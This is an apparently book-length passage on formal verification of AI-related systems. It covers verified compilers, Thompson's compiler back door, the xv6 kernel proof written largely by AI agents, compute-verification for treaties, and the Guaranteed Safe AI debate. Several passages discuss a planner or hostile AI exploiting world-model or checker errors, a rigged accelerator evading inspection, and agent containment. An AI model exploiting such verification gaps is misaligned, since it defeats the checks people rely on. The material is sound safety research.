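Even a perfect checker starts from a mathematical description of the network, which somebody has to produce from a file. Most verifiers read the ONNX format, which has no formal definition of what its operations compute. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) points out that the documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, only as taking an input and a filter and computing the output. For other operations, it refers readers to software such as NumPy or PyTorch. Two programs can therefore read the same file differently, and nobody can prove either correct until the format has a formal definition. An ONNX working group is preparing a stricter version for safety-related systems.

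A certificate usually concerns exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds. The multipliers can show how much rounding the proof tolerates. Suppose the computed values of $h$ and $y$ in the small network can each differ by up to $\varepsilon$ from what their formulas give. Two inequalities in the active leaf become weaker by $\varepsilon$, and the sum becomes

$$0 \le -\tfrac12 + 2\varepsilon.$$

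This is still false if $\varepsilon$ is below ¼, so the same certificate covers the rounded network. Engineers still have to establish $\varepsilon$ for the real hardware, and the rounding errors in a deep network may add up to more than the proof allows. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for graphics processors.

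Rounding also affects counterexamples. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small amount, so one tool could correctly prove a claim while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly in the region, but a tool still kept its points if the output missed the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001. Such a near miss no longer counted against tools that had answered "unsatisfiable".

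Encoding the property can also introduce errors. The competition's format, VNN-LIB, describes counterexamples, so whoever writes the file has to negate the claim correctly. Stating in full that small changes to one image don't change its label can take a couple of thousand lines. Version 1.0 had no formal definition, and every tool had its own parser with slightly different rules. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers, and every problem set in the main track is available in it. Languages such as CAISAR and Vehicle let people write a short statement and generate the long file automatically. Reviewers then have much less to read, but they have to trust the generator. Neither the new format nor these languages establish that the property captures safety.

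The rest of the system also has to use the network as the proof assumes. Komendantskaya gives the example of a network that sets a car's acceleration from its distance and speed relative to the car in front. The sensors measure physical quantities, but the network receives numbers scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A certificate can show that the network brakes hard enough for every scaled input in the dangerous region. If the scaling code divides by the wrong number, the certificate is still valid and the car may brake too late. The Vehicle tool can connect the solver's result to a proof, written in the proof assistant Agda, about the surrounding program, so that the proof also covers the scaling.

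Finally, the device must run the network that the checker examined. If the checker reads the network file directly, it can record a cryptographic hash of the file, and the device can refuse to load any file whose hash differs. Even storing the weights at lower precision to save memory changes the hash, so developers who do this need a new certificate.

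## Shrinking trust in compilers, operating systems and hardware

A proof that a checker is correct usually concerns its source code, but the program that accepts or rejects a certificate is machine code running on a chip. The Lean checker con-leche comes with such a proof, but nobody has verified the compiler that builds it. Porto (2025), in *Question about verification of the C IR output*, asked Lean's community what they relied on instead. One reply was that Lean's compiler is written in Lean and compiles itself, so a mistake in it would probably cause a crash or fail one of hundreds of tests. Bailey, who wrote nanoda, thought a verified path from a checker down to the hardware was still very far off. Researchers have built large parts of such a path, but mostly for systems other than Lean.

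### Proving a compiler correct

CakeML is the dialect of ML on which Candle runs. Its developers wrote its compiler as a function in HOL4's logic and produced a machine-checked proof that a compiled program behaves as its source program does. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), which describes a related language that reuses the later stages of this compiler, explains that the source program and the machine code must have exactly the same input and output events, provided that the machine code has enough stack space. CakeML's compiler can produce code for six types of processor, and the proof for each relies on a detailed model of that processor's instructions.

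The compiler must also be compiled. If an ordinary compiler introduced an error at this step, the proof about the source code would not hold for the compiled program. *Computational Logic* (2017) explains that CakeML's developers used HOL4 for this step. HOL4 computed the result of running the compiler on its own source code, and each step of the computation was an inference in the logic. This produced a theorem that the compiler's source code translates to a particular sequence of bytes, and people run those bytes as the compiler.

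*Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* (Tan, Heule and Myreen, 2023) presents cake_lpr, a SAT proof checker designed for a format that extends LRAT and allows shorter proofs of some formulas. According to a description published by the SAT Competition, the checker's final theorem covers the compiled program and states that if it prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the file named on the command line contains an unsatisfiable formula. The theorem assumes an ordinary PC processor set up as CakeML expects and a file system that behaves like CakeML's model of one. The program may run out of memory before it reaches a verdict, but this is safe because it then doesn't report the formula as unsatisfiable.

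The theorem also covers the parser, which matters because of errors like Sundance's, where a valid proof concerned the wrong problem. Tan and colleagues proved that if $\varphi$ is any formula, then

$$\mathrm{parse}(\mathrm{print}(\varphi)) = \varphi,$$

so a parser that dropped a minus sign, for example, would have failed the proof.

Other projects still rely on some unverified code. *Dandelion* (2022) checks how closely a polynomial approximates a function such as the sine. A single multiplication of large fractions could take six hours inside HOL4, so the developers compiled the slow part of the checker with CakeML. The resulting verified program gets its input from an unverified parser, so a parsing error could lead it to confirm a claim about a different polynomial.

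### Checking one compilation at a time

Engineers who want to keep using an ordinary compiler can use translation validation, as the developers of seL4 did for their kernel and Philipp did for queries from Verus. Suppose a program multiplies a 32-bit number $x$ by 8, and the compiler replaces the multiplication with a faster instruction that shifts the bits three places to the left. The validator has to prove that

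$$8x \equiv x \ll 3 \pmod{2^{32}}$$

for every $x$, where $\ll$ stands for the shift. An SMT solver can do this easily.

Working out what the machine code computes is often the harder part. *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994), 28 February 1948 -- 22 August 2017* (2018), a biography of HOL's creator, describes a decompiler that Magnus Myreen wrote for this. The decompiler turns machine instructions into a mathematical function, and HOL4 automatically proves that the function matches the instructions. The validator can then compare this function with the source code.

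Translation validation lets developers use a mature compiler such as GCC without proving anything about how it works. However, the validator may reject a correct translation because it can't verify an optimisation, and developers then have to change the compiler's settings or improve the validator. A verified compiler avoids these false rejections, but developers have to prove each new optimisation correct. Both methods need a mathematical model of the processor's instructions to define what the machine code does.

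### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes an attack that leaves no trace in any source code. Thompson targeted the Unix login program, but the same attack would work on a proof checker.

An attacker changes a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the checker, it adds a back door that makes the checker accept any proof containing a secret mark. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this change, so the attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker compiles this version once, then restores the original source. The source is now clean, but the compiled compiler still contains both changes and inserts them into each new version compiled from that source.

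David A. Wheeler, who co-wrote the Metamath book, developed a test for this attack called *diverse double-compiling*. Let $s$ be the clean source and $A$ the suspect compiler, which should reproduce itself exactly when it compiles $s$. The tester takes an unrelated compiler $T$ and builds

$$A_1 = T(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_2 = A_1(s),$$

where $T(s)$ means the program that $T$ produces from $s$. $A_1$ will usually differ from $A$, because $T$ chooses different instructions. But if $T$ translated $s$ correctly, $A_1$ does what the source specifies, so its output $A_2$ should match an honest $A$ bit for bit. If $A$ has a hidden back door, the two files will differ, unless $T$ has a matching one.

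The test needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same source. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to check the source for back doors and bugs.

Developers can also avoid relying on existing compiler binaries by building everything from a tiny program. In 2023 the Linux distribution GNU Guix announced that it could start from a 357-byte program, short enough for a person to check by hand, that only converts pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. This program builds a slightly more capable tool, that tool builds another, and the chain continues to a small C compiler and then GCC. Each stage has readable source code, although there is a lot of it. The builds still ran on an existing Linux kernel and were controlled by a prebuilt interpreter, so some existing binaries remained in the trusted base.

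CakeML's compiler avoids the attack in a different way, because HOL4 derived the compiler's machine code by logical inference. But HOL4 runs on an ML system that was compiled in the usual way. A back door in that system would have to make HOL4 produce a false theorem about CakeML's machine code. That seems much harder than adding a few instructions to a login program, but no proof rules it out.

### A verified processor

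Andreas Lööw and colleagues extended CakeML's guarantee to hardware in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019). They designed a simple processor called Silver and proved in HOL4 that it carries out its instructions correctly. They also generated a description of the processor in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, with a proof that the description matches the design. They ran Silver on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure.

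Their theorem connects a program's source code to the behaviour of the Verilog circuit, which removes the model of Silver's instructions from the trusted base. If that model contained a mistake, the compiler and the processor would both implement the mistake, and the program would still behave correctly. On a processor that somebody else designed, the same mistake could make the compiled program behave incorrectly.

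Lööw and colleagues still had to trust their formal definition of Verilog, the manufacturer's tools that configured the FPGA, and the FPGA itself. In 2021 Lööw added Lutsig, a verified Verilog compiler (listed in CakeML's *Publications*) that can replace some of the manufacturer's tools.

### The xv6 kernel

Silver's programs run with only a thin layer of support code, but most checkers run on an operating system. In September 2026, M. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT released a proof about a complete operating-system kernel (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*). The kernel is from xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and runs on RISC-V, a processor instruction set that any manufacturer may use.

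Doing all the proofs on the compiled kernel, which has 8,725 instructions, removed the compiler from the trusted base. Any change to the source code moves addresses in the compiled kernel and breaks many proofs. Human proof writers would hardly have put up with this, but AI agents repaired the proofs after each of 26 updates, usually in about 35 minutes.

The main theorem is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of several listed errors on the console, no matter how its eight processor cores interleave their work or when the power fails. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated part of it, and Claude Code agents wrote almost all of the rest. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach and many of the abstractions. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented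 computers.

They found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. For example, the kernel loaded a new program without clearing the processor's store of recently used instructions, so the processor could execute instructions left over from an earlier program.

The theorem only restricts what the system may print, so a system that prints nothing satisfies it. It doesn't show that programs can't read each other's secrets. It also assumes stricter rules about the order of memory operations than RISC-V requires, so it doesn't cover every compliant RISC-V chip.

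Rocq checks the proof, but people have to trust the definitions in the theorem:

| Definitions | Lines |
|---|---|
| RISC-V processor core | 21,212 |
| Console, disk and interrupt devices | 1,797 |
| What the console may show | 1,591 |
| Shared memory and the rest of the machine | 1,202 |
| Initial contents of the disk | 37 |

That is about 25,800 lines, nearly four times as many as xv6 itself. Most come from RISC-V International's model of the processor, written in a language called Sail. A formal model of the machine has therefore replaced the assumption that the hardware works as programmers expect, but the model can also be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the Sail model that could restore a page of memory after another core had removed it. When an agent later converted the project to Lean, it found that Sail's translator to Lean evaluated both halves of an "and" even if the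 first was false. The Rocq version relies on a similar translator.

To look for such errors, they ran 77 tests on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and checked whether the model allowed each result. They found 35 discrepancies. In the most serious, the model handled disk requests strictly in order, while the emulator could reorder them, so the agents had to revise the model and the disk driver's proof. Such tests can expose behaviour that the model wrongly excludes, but they can't show that none remains.

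The trusted base also includes Rocq's kernel and a Python script that copies the compiled xv6 kernel into Rocq. The theorem also has to be worth proving. Late in the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned that their crash theorem was empty because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had noted this in a long design document that neither of them had read in full.

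### From Lean to a chip design

In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing AI agents to build a compiler, a small multitasking system and a RISC-V processor design in five weeks. In August he submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, a service that manufactures small designs together on one chip.

Lean's kernel checks the link from the specification to the circuit designs that Lean generates. Later links rely on equivalence checks with a SAT solver. Suppose one circuit computes $\neg(a \wedge b)$ and another computes $\neg a \vee \neg b$. The checking tool combines them into

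$$\big(\neg(a \wedge b)\big) \oplus \big(\neg a \vee \neg b\big),$$

where $\oplus$ is true exactly when its two sides differ. If the solver finds that this formula is unsatisfiable, the circuits agree on every input. The open-source tool Yosys made such comparisons between the generated designs, the Verilog code and the final list of gates. Hickey used SAT here because no public tool could import general Verilog into Lean. A program such as cake_lpr could check the solver's certificates, but users would still have to trust Yosys to translate the circuits into formulas.

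The kernel-checked link covers less of the processor than the title suggests. Of the 902 flip-flops (one-bit storage elements) in the design submitted on 10 August, 288 came from designs that Lean had generated and 614 from Verilog that AI agents had written directly. Hickey later submitted a revised version with 1,468 flip-flops but hasn't said what share of those came from Lean-generated designs. This is also one specialist's account of his own project, and the chip isn't due until May 2027.

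A correct list of gates doesn't guarantee a correct chip. Researchers have built malicious circuits by changing only the *dopants*, impurities that control how transistors conduct. This adds no gates, leaves the layout unchanged, and is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

### Simple machines for checkers, accelerators for networks

People who run proof checkers can reduce the risk from a bad chip by using several unrelated ones. A checker works with whole numbers and symbols, so every working machine should give the same verdict, and users can easily compare the verdicts. The hardware can be slow, and even the Pythagorean triples proof needed very little memory to check. An old PC, an Arm phone and a RISC-V board could each check the same certificate, ideally with separately written checkers, and a back door in one machine wouldn't affect the others.

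Large neural networks run too slowly on simple processors. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, which is about one word. A simple processor that does a billion operations per second would take more than three minutes. Developers therefore use accelerators, whose circuits are trade secrets and whose drivers and compilers are very large. Nobody has verified a complete system of this kind. Accelerators also round results in different orders, so two that both work properly can produce different outputs.

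For AI-written proofs, this hardly matters, because the checker runs on the simple machine. It matters much more when the network itself controls something, because a certificate about the network is useless if the accelerator computes a different function. Small networks can avoid the problem by running on the simple machine too. An ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network has about 13,000 weights, so even a processor that does a million multiplications per second could run it more than 70 times a second.

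### MIRI's proposal for distrustful governments

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya applies a similar division to large accelerators. This working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, considers an AI treaty between rival governments. One country, the operator, runs a data centre, and the other, the inspector, wants to know that the data centre performs only permitted computations. The operator doesn't want to reveal its models or customers' data, and neither side trusts the other's chips.

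Devices on the data centre's network cables would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator keeps the traffic. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed evaluation room. There, computers trusted by the operator, the inspector and a third party repeat the computations. Nothing leaves the room unless their results agree.

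Both sides have to trust the parts that control where data can go, so Cankaya makes these parts as simple as possible. For example, a splitter made of fused glass fibres copies a light signal to both sides, and either side can inspect the splitter under a microscope. Only one side has to trust a more complicated device.

Repeating an AI computation requires fast accelerators, which even their owner may not trust. Cankaya therefore pairs each accelerator, called an executor, with a minimal device called an instructor. The instructor gives the executor the inputs but not the operator's claimed output, so the executor can't pass by copying it. The instructor then compares the two outputs itself. But the operator supplies the inputs, and could presumably hide the claimed output in them for an executor it had rigged. The design therefore still depends on separate computers from different suppliers.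 These computers must also share little software, or they may fail together like the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction $p$ of the operator's records is false, the chance that $n$ random checks find at least one false record is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With 300 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 1% of its records, however many records there are. If the operator falsifies 0.1%, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks to have the same chance.

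The computers' results can match only if they reproduce the original rounding exactly. The operator would have to record details such as the type of accelerator, the software versions and how many requests the accelerator processed together. Cankaya argues that other hardware can then repeat the same arithmetic, but his emulator is an unoptimised proof of concept. Nobody has built the whole system, and he lists many open problems, including how to tell cheating from a random hardware fault.

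As an alternative to the evaluation room, Cankaya considers *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a computation was done correctly and reveal nothing about its secret inputs. The inspector could check them on its own simple machine, but producing them is still slow. He cites a system that took 803 seconds on one accelerator to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. These proofs also work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet made them reproduce an accelerator's rounding efficiently.

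## Why world models and safety specifications stay in the trusted base

Cankaya's inspector could confirm which computations a data centre had carried out, but not whether acting on the results would be safe. Safety depends on what happens afterwards, so guaranteeing it requires a description of the world and a definition of harm. A smaller kernel or a verified compiler doesn't make either more accurate.

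### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a general framework for such guarantees with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

Formally, a policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action the AI might take, based on everything it has seen and done so far. A world model $m$ takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns one or more probability distributions over what happens next. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, such as the probability of a serious accident. The verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$, and the system passes if the result is in a permitted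 range, for example

$$\psi(\pi, m) \le 10^{-6}.$$

The definition places no conditions on how developers build the AI. A neural network that nobody understands could satisfy it if the verifier can establish the bound.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
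| 1 | black-box simulator learned from data | human judges' intuitions | improvised tests |
| 2 | learned causal models, tested against ones that people made | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standard tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | handwritten, for a few limited properties | randomised tests |
| 4 | models proved to follow from the laws of physics | logic, with neural networks linking its terms to physical states | fuzzing |
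| 5 | none needed, because the property holds in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | fuzzing that also uses the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | handwritten, for comprehensive properties | sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | everything people want, in every context | such sampling, combined with fuzzing of internal states |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
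| 9 | | | a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. It considers level 9 enough for a formal proof, because people can rely on a small checker instead of reading the proof. Small checkers, certificates and verified compilers make level 9 more trustworthy, but they don't raise the level of the world model or the specification.

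### What a proof leaves open

Suppose an AI controls a reactor vessel that may burst above 100 bar. In the world model, the pressure rises by at most 2 bar a minute while the relief valve is closed, and a proof shows that the controller keeps it below the limit. If the operators switch to a chemical that reacts faster, the pressure may rise by 12 bar a minute and the vessel may burst, even though every step of the proof is still valid.

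Engineers could try to prove the figure of 2 bar from chemistry, and the chemistry from physics, which would take the model to level 4. This would replace a rough assumption with better-tested ones. But scientists accept the laws of physics because of experiments, and the proof would also need measurements of this particular vessel and its contents. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

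The specification has a similar gap between the formula and what people mean. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm in which every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility representing what is normal. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and some other action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a medical AI prescribes a drug that leaves a patient with a health score of 0.6, when another drug would have led to 0.9. The AI did no harm if the default for comparison is the usual result of no treatment, say 0.5, but it did harm if the default is the usual result of good care, say 0.8. A proof can establish either conclusion once somebody has chosen the default, but it can't show which default is right. Doctors and patients have to argue about that, and may reasonably disagree.

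### The e + d bound

Evidence about the world model can be combined with the proof in a simple inequality. Let $H$ be the event that harm occurs, and suppose the verifier shows that its probability under the model is at most $e$. Write $Q(A)$ for the model's probability of an event $A$ while the AI is running, and $P(A)$ for the true probability. If these differ by at most $d$ for every event, then

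$$P(H) \;\le\; Q(H) + |P(H) - Q(H)| \;\le\; e + d.$$

If $e$ is one in a million and $d$ is one in a hundred, the bound is 1.0001%. A proof that reduced $e$ to zero would lower the bound only to 1%, while a model that halved $d$ would lower it to about 0.5%. As with the sum over the layers of a guarantee, effort should go to the largest term, and the true risk may be far below the bound.

Errors accumulate as the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. If a proof covers all $n$ steps, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least

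$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With one step a minute and a per-step failure bound $\epsilon$ of one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. One proposal is to deploy a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This makes the proof easier, but 365 daily guarantees carry the same total risk as one yearly guarantee unless engineers use the new data to correct the world model.

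### Why d is hard to know

The inequality depends only on the gap for the event $H$. But to measure that gap directly, engineers would have to know how often harm happens, and then they wouldn't need the model. Confirming that the rate is at most one in a million would take about three million runs without harm, and some harms are too serious to risk even once. In practice, engineers check the model against ordinary events and hope it is about as accurate for rare ones.

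The comparison also uses data from before the AI was in use, and the AI may change what the data describe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers becoming more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A million safe miles from the first year would then overstate how safe the cars are later.

A capable planner can repeatedly choose plans that the world model gets wrong, even if the model is rarely wrong. Suppose the planner compares 10,000 heating schedules for the reactor vessel, and the model is right about all but one. The model omits that steel weakens when very hot, so it rates the hottest schedule as both safe and the most productive. A planner that looks for the highest output will pick that schedule every time, whereas a random choice would land on it about once in 10,000 tries.

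This planner isn't hostile and has no information that the model is wrong. But the error $d$ has to be small for whichever plan the AI chooses, and a more capable AI searches through more plans, so an estimate of $d$ from a weaker system may be much too low for a stronger one. A hostile AI could deliberately look for errors in the model, as a dishonest prover looks for bugs in a checker.

Specifications have the same weakness. If "harm" is too hard to define, engineers may use a correlated measure instead, such as hospital admissions. An AI required to keep admissions low could do so by making hospitals harder to reach. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing.

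### Ways to trust the model less

Engineers can avoid most of the world model by making claims only about software, because a programming language can be formally defined in a way that a vessel or a patient can't. *Containment Verification* (2026) applies this approach to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building AI agents. The proof treats the AI as a procedure that may return any action, and shows that the surrounding code still meets a specification of what may cross the boundary to the outside world. The result therefore doesn't depend on how well the AI's developers trained it.

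The British research agency ARIA argues in its cybersecurity call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that an attacker who can only send bits over a network wins by driving a program into a state its designers didn't intend, so a proof that no such state exists rules out these attacks. The claim excludes attacks that trick people, exploit wrong settings, tamper with suppliers or measure a machine's physical emissions. ARIA cites estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would leave most of the cost. Claims about software also don't guarantee anything about the consequences of using it. A verified framework might let an agent send only approved types of email, but the agent could still use one to defraud somebody.

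Where a physical model is unavoidable, engineers can verify the AI against a set of models instead of one. Suppose the vessel's controller reads the pressure once a minute and opens the relief valve when the reading is above $T$ bar. If the pressure can rise by $r$ bar between readings, and opening the valve stops the rise, the vessel is safe when

$$T + r \le 100.$$

If the engineers are sure that $r$ is 2, they can set $T$ at 98. If they think it could be anything from 2 to 4, they have to set $T$ at 96, and the vessel produces a little less.

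For a probabilistic guarantee, the verifier has to show that the probability of harm is at most $e$ under every model in the set. The bound $e + d$ then holds if the truth is within $d$ of at least one model. Adding models can reduce $d$, but it can also raise $e$, because the AI has to be safe in more possible worlds. Engineers could instead weight the models by how likely they are and average the risk. If the risk is one in a million under models with 99% of the weight and 50% under the rest, the average is about 0.5%, while the worst case is 50%. The average is more useful if the weights are right, but wrong weights add another source of error. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both uncertainty that people can put a probability on and uncertainty that they can't.

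*Conservative over-approximation* replaces complicated behaviour with a simpler description that allows more than can really happen. The vessel's engineers might assume only that the pressure never rises by more than 6 bar a minute, without modelling the reaction, and so set $T$ at 94. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for people, whom nobody can model both accurately and intelligibly. The model lists what a person might do, without probabilities, and the AI has to be safe in every case. This reduces performance, sometimes to nothing. If the model says other drivers may swerve into a self-driving car at any moment, the car can't be verified as safe while it is moving, and perhaps not even while it is parked.

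Engineers can also check the model's assumptions while the system runs. A monitor might read the vessel's pressure every ten seconds and shut off the heating if it has risen by more than 1 bar. If a reaction gets out of control at 94 bar and adds 12 bar a minute, the monitor acts at 96 bar, whereas the controller's next reading could come at 106. But a sudden jump of 10 bar would still pass the limit before the monitor's next reading. The fallback needs its own guarantee. A vessel can stop heating, but a self-driving car can't just switch off on a motorway, so it needs a backup controller that can bring it to a safe stop.

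Run-time checks reduce availability, since a false alarm stops the plant. They also need a warning sign that instruments can detect in time. It isn't clear what a monitor should measure if the harm is a chatbot slowly misleading its users.

The last option is to keep the domain narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A machine that compares each order with a fixed list needs no model of the human body, but it offers no protection against a pathogen that isn't on the list. Companies that want one AI for many jobs also have little reason to accept a narrow domain.

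### The debate over provable safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both worked on the framework, had made a more ambitious case in 2023, arguing that provable safety is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Their plan, as Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, starts with simple sensors, memory chips and processors, each with a proof from physics that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Larger systems would combine these parts and their proofs. Ordinary verified programs would replace neural networks where possible.

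Tegmark would make it illegal to release AGI without quantitative safety bounds, as it already is for drugs. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he gives a toy example of verification. An automated tool examined a neural network that had learned to add numbers and turned it into Python code. Researchers then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Addition is an unusually favourable case because everyone agrees on the specification and no world model is needed.

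Dickson (2024) replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool on the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

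His objections about biology are harder to answer. He argues that to predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, researchers would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over a period of years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers also lack the starting data for such a simulation. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain at the same detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

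*Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk, describes such proposals as asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work, and doubts that systems limited to this task could compete with generally capable AI.

One commenter thought that Dickson had addressed a much harder problem than the framework poses, since a synthesiser only has to refuse certain pathogens. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes both such a synthesiser and an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection seems right about the verifying AI and mostly irrelevant to the synthesiser.

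Omohundro answered in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the laws of physics for everyday conditions are completely known, and that engineers already have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits. Another commenter replied that physicists rely on experiments to find a different approximation for each problem. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure. Even if Omohundro is right about the laws, engineers need measurements of the starting conditions and a calculation that finishes in time.

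His better argument is that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This works for processors and firewalls but doesn't help with cells, markets or voters, which nobody designed. It may not cover all harm from software either. A commenter asked how anyone could prove that a program's ordinary-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. The proof would need a model of every system the program might reach.

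Omohundro then said his main aim was to protect infrastructure, including the hardware that AI runs on, from AI attacks. When a critic objected that a hostile AI could build its own hardware in a hidden place, he agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models more generally, arguing that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model at least states them where others can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't make $d$ small. They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But people might not be able to read or audit the AI's model. The AI might also succeed by trying things and correcting its mistakes, which requires much less foresight than a proof made in advance.

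Part of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Dickson thinks the framework's supporters want a failure rate of zero, and he does not object to rough estimates from models. But the framework's definition also accepts an upper bound on the probability of harm, and in some cases an estimate of that bound. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The models were clearly useful even though nobody proved that the bridges were safe.

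In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026, and he believed this would lead to many safety applications. The AI-written proofs of 2026 largely confirm the experts' forecast, but the applications so far are mostly in mathematics and software. Dickson had expected AI to help more with proving than with modelling. The xv6 project supports his view, because AI agents wrote most of its proof, but tests still found errors in its model of the machine.

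### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, the largest attempt to build guaranteed safe AI, has moved in the same direction. It started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The plan was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine British teams were to develop methods for such guarantees.

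The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. ARIA also funds 22 theory projects, many of them on how to represent uncertainty or combine models of different kinds.

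ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had hoped to offer a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. It dropped the round because rapid progress had shown that assumption to be false. Existing projects on physical systems continue, but even a narrow domain takes a lot of work. To model pharmaceutical supply chains, one project's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.

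Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she considers an international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. She expects the trusted base to consist increasingly of specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and the programme is funding tools that help people examine both. For scientific models, such as climate or epidemic models, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. The programme still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as its tools improve, but it ends in late 2027.

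By early December 2026, ARIA was spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In each eight-week cycle, a separate team spends a week trying to break what the project teams have verified. According to the call for proposals, this testing is necessary because the specification may be incomplete, the list of expected attacks may omit real ones, and the trusted computing base may contain assumptions that fail in use.

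## Human review of formal statements

ARIA's attack teams look for bad specifications in software that developers have already verified. Reviewers can find some of these errors earlier and with less effort by reading the specification before anyone relies on it. Once AI agents write the proofs and kernels check them, this reading is most of the work left for people. Reviewers can skip the proof, but they have to read the statement, every definition it depends on and the axioms, and understand the notation the system uses to display them.

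### Reading a theorem

Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis takes up only a few lines. In ordinary symbols, it is the claim that for every complex number $s$,

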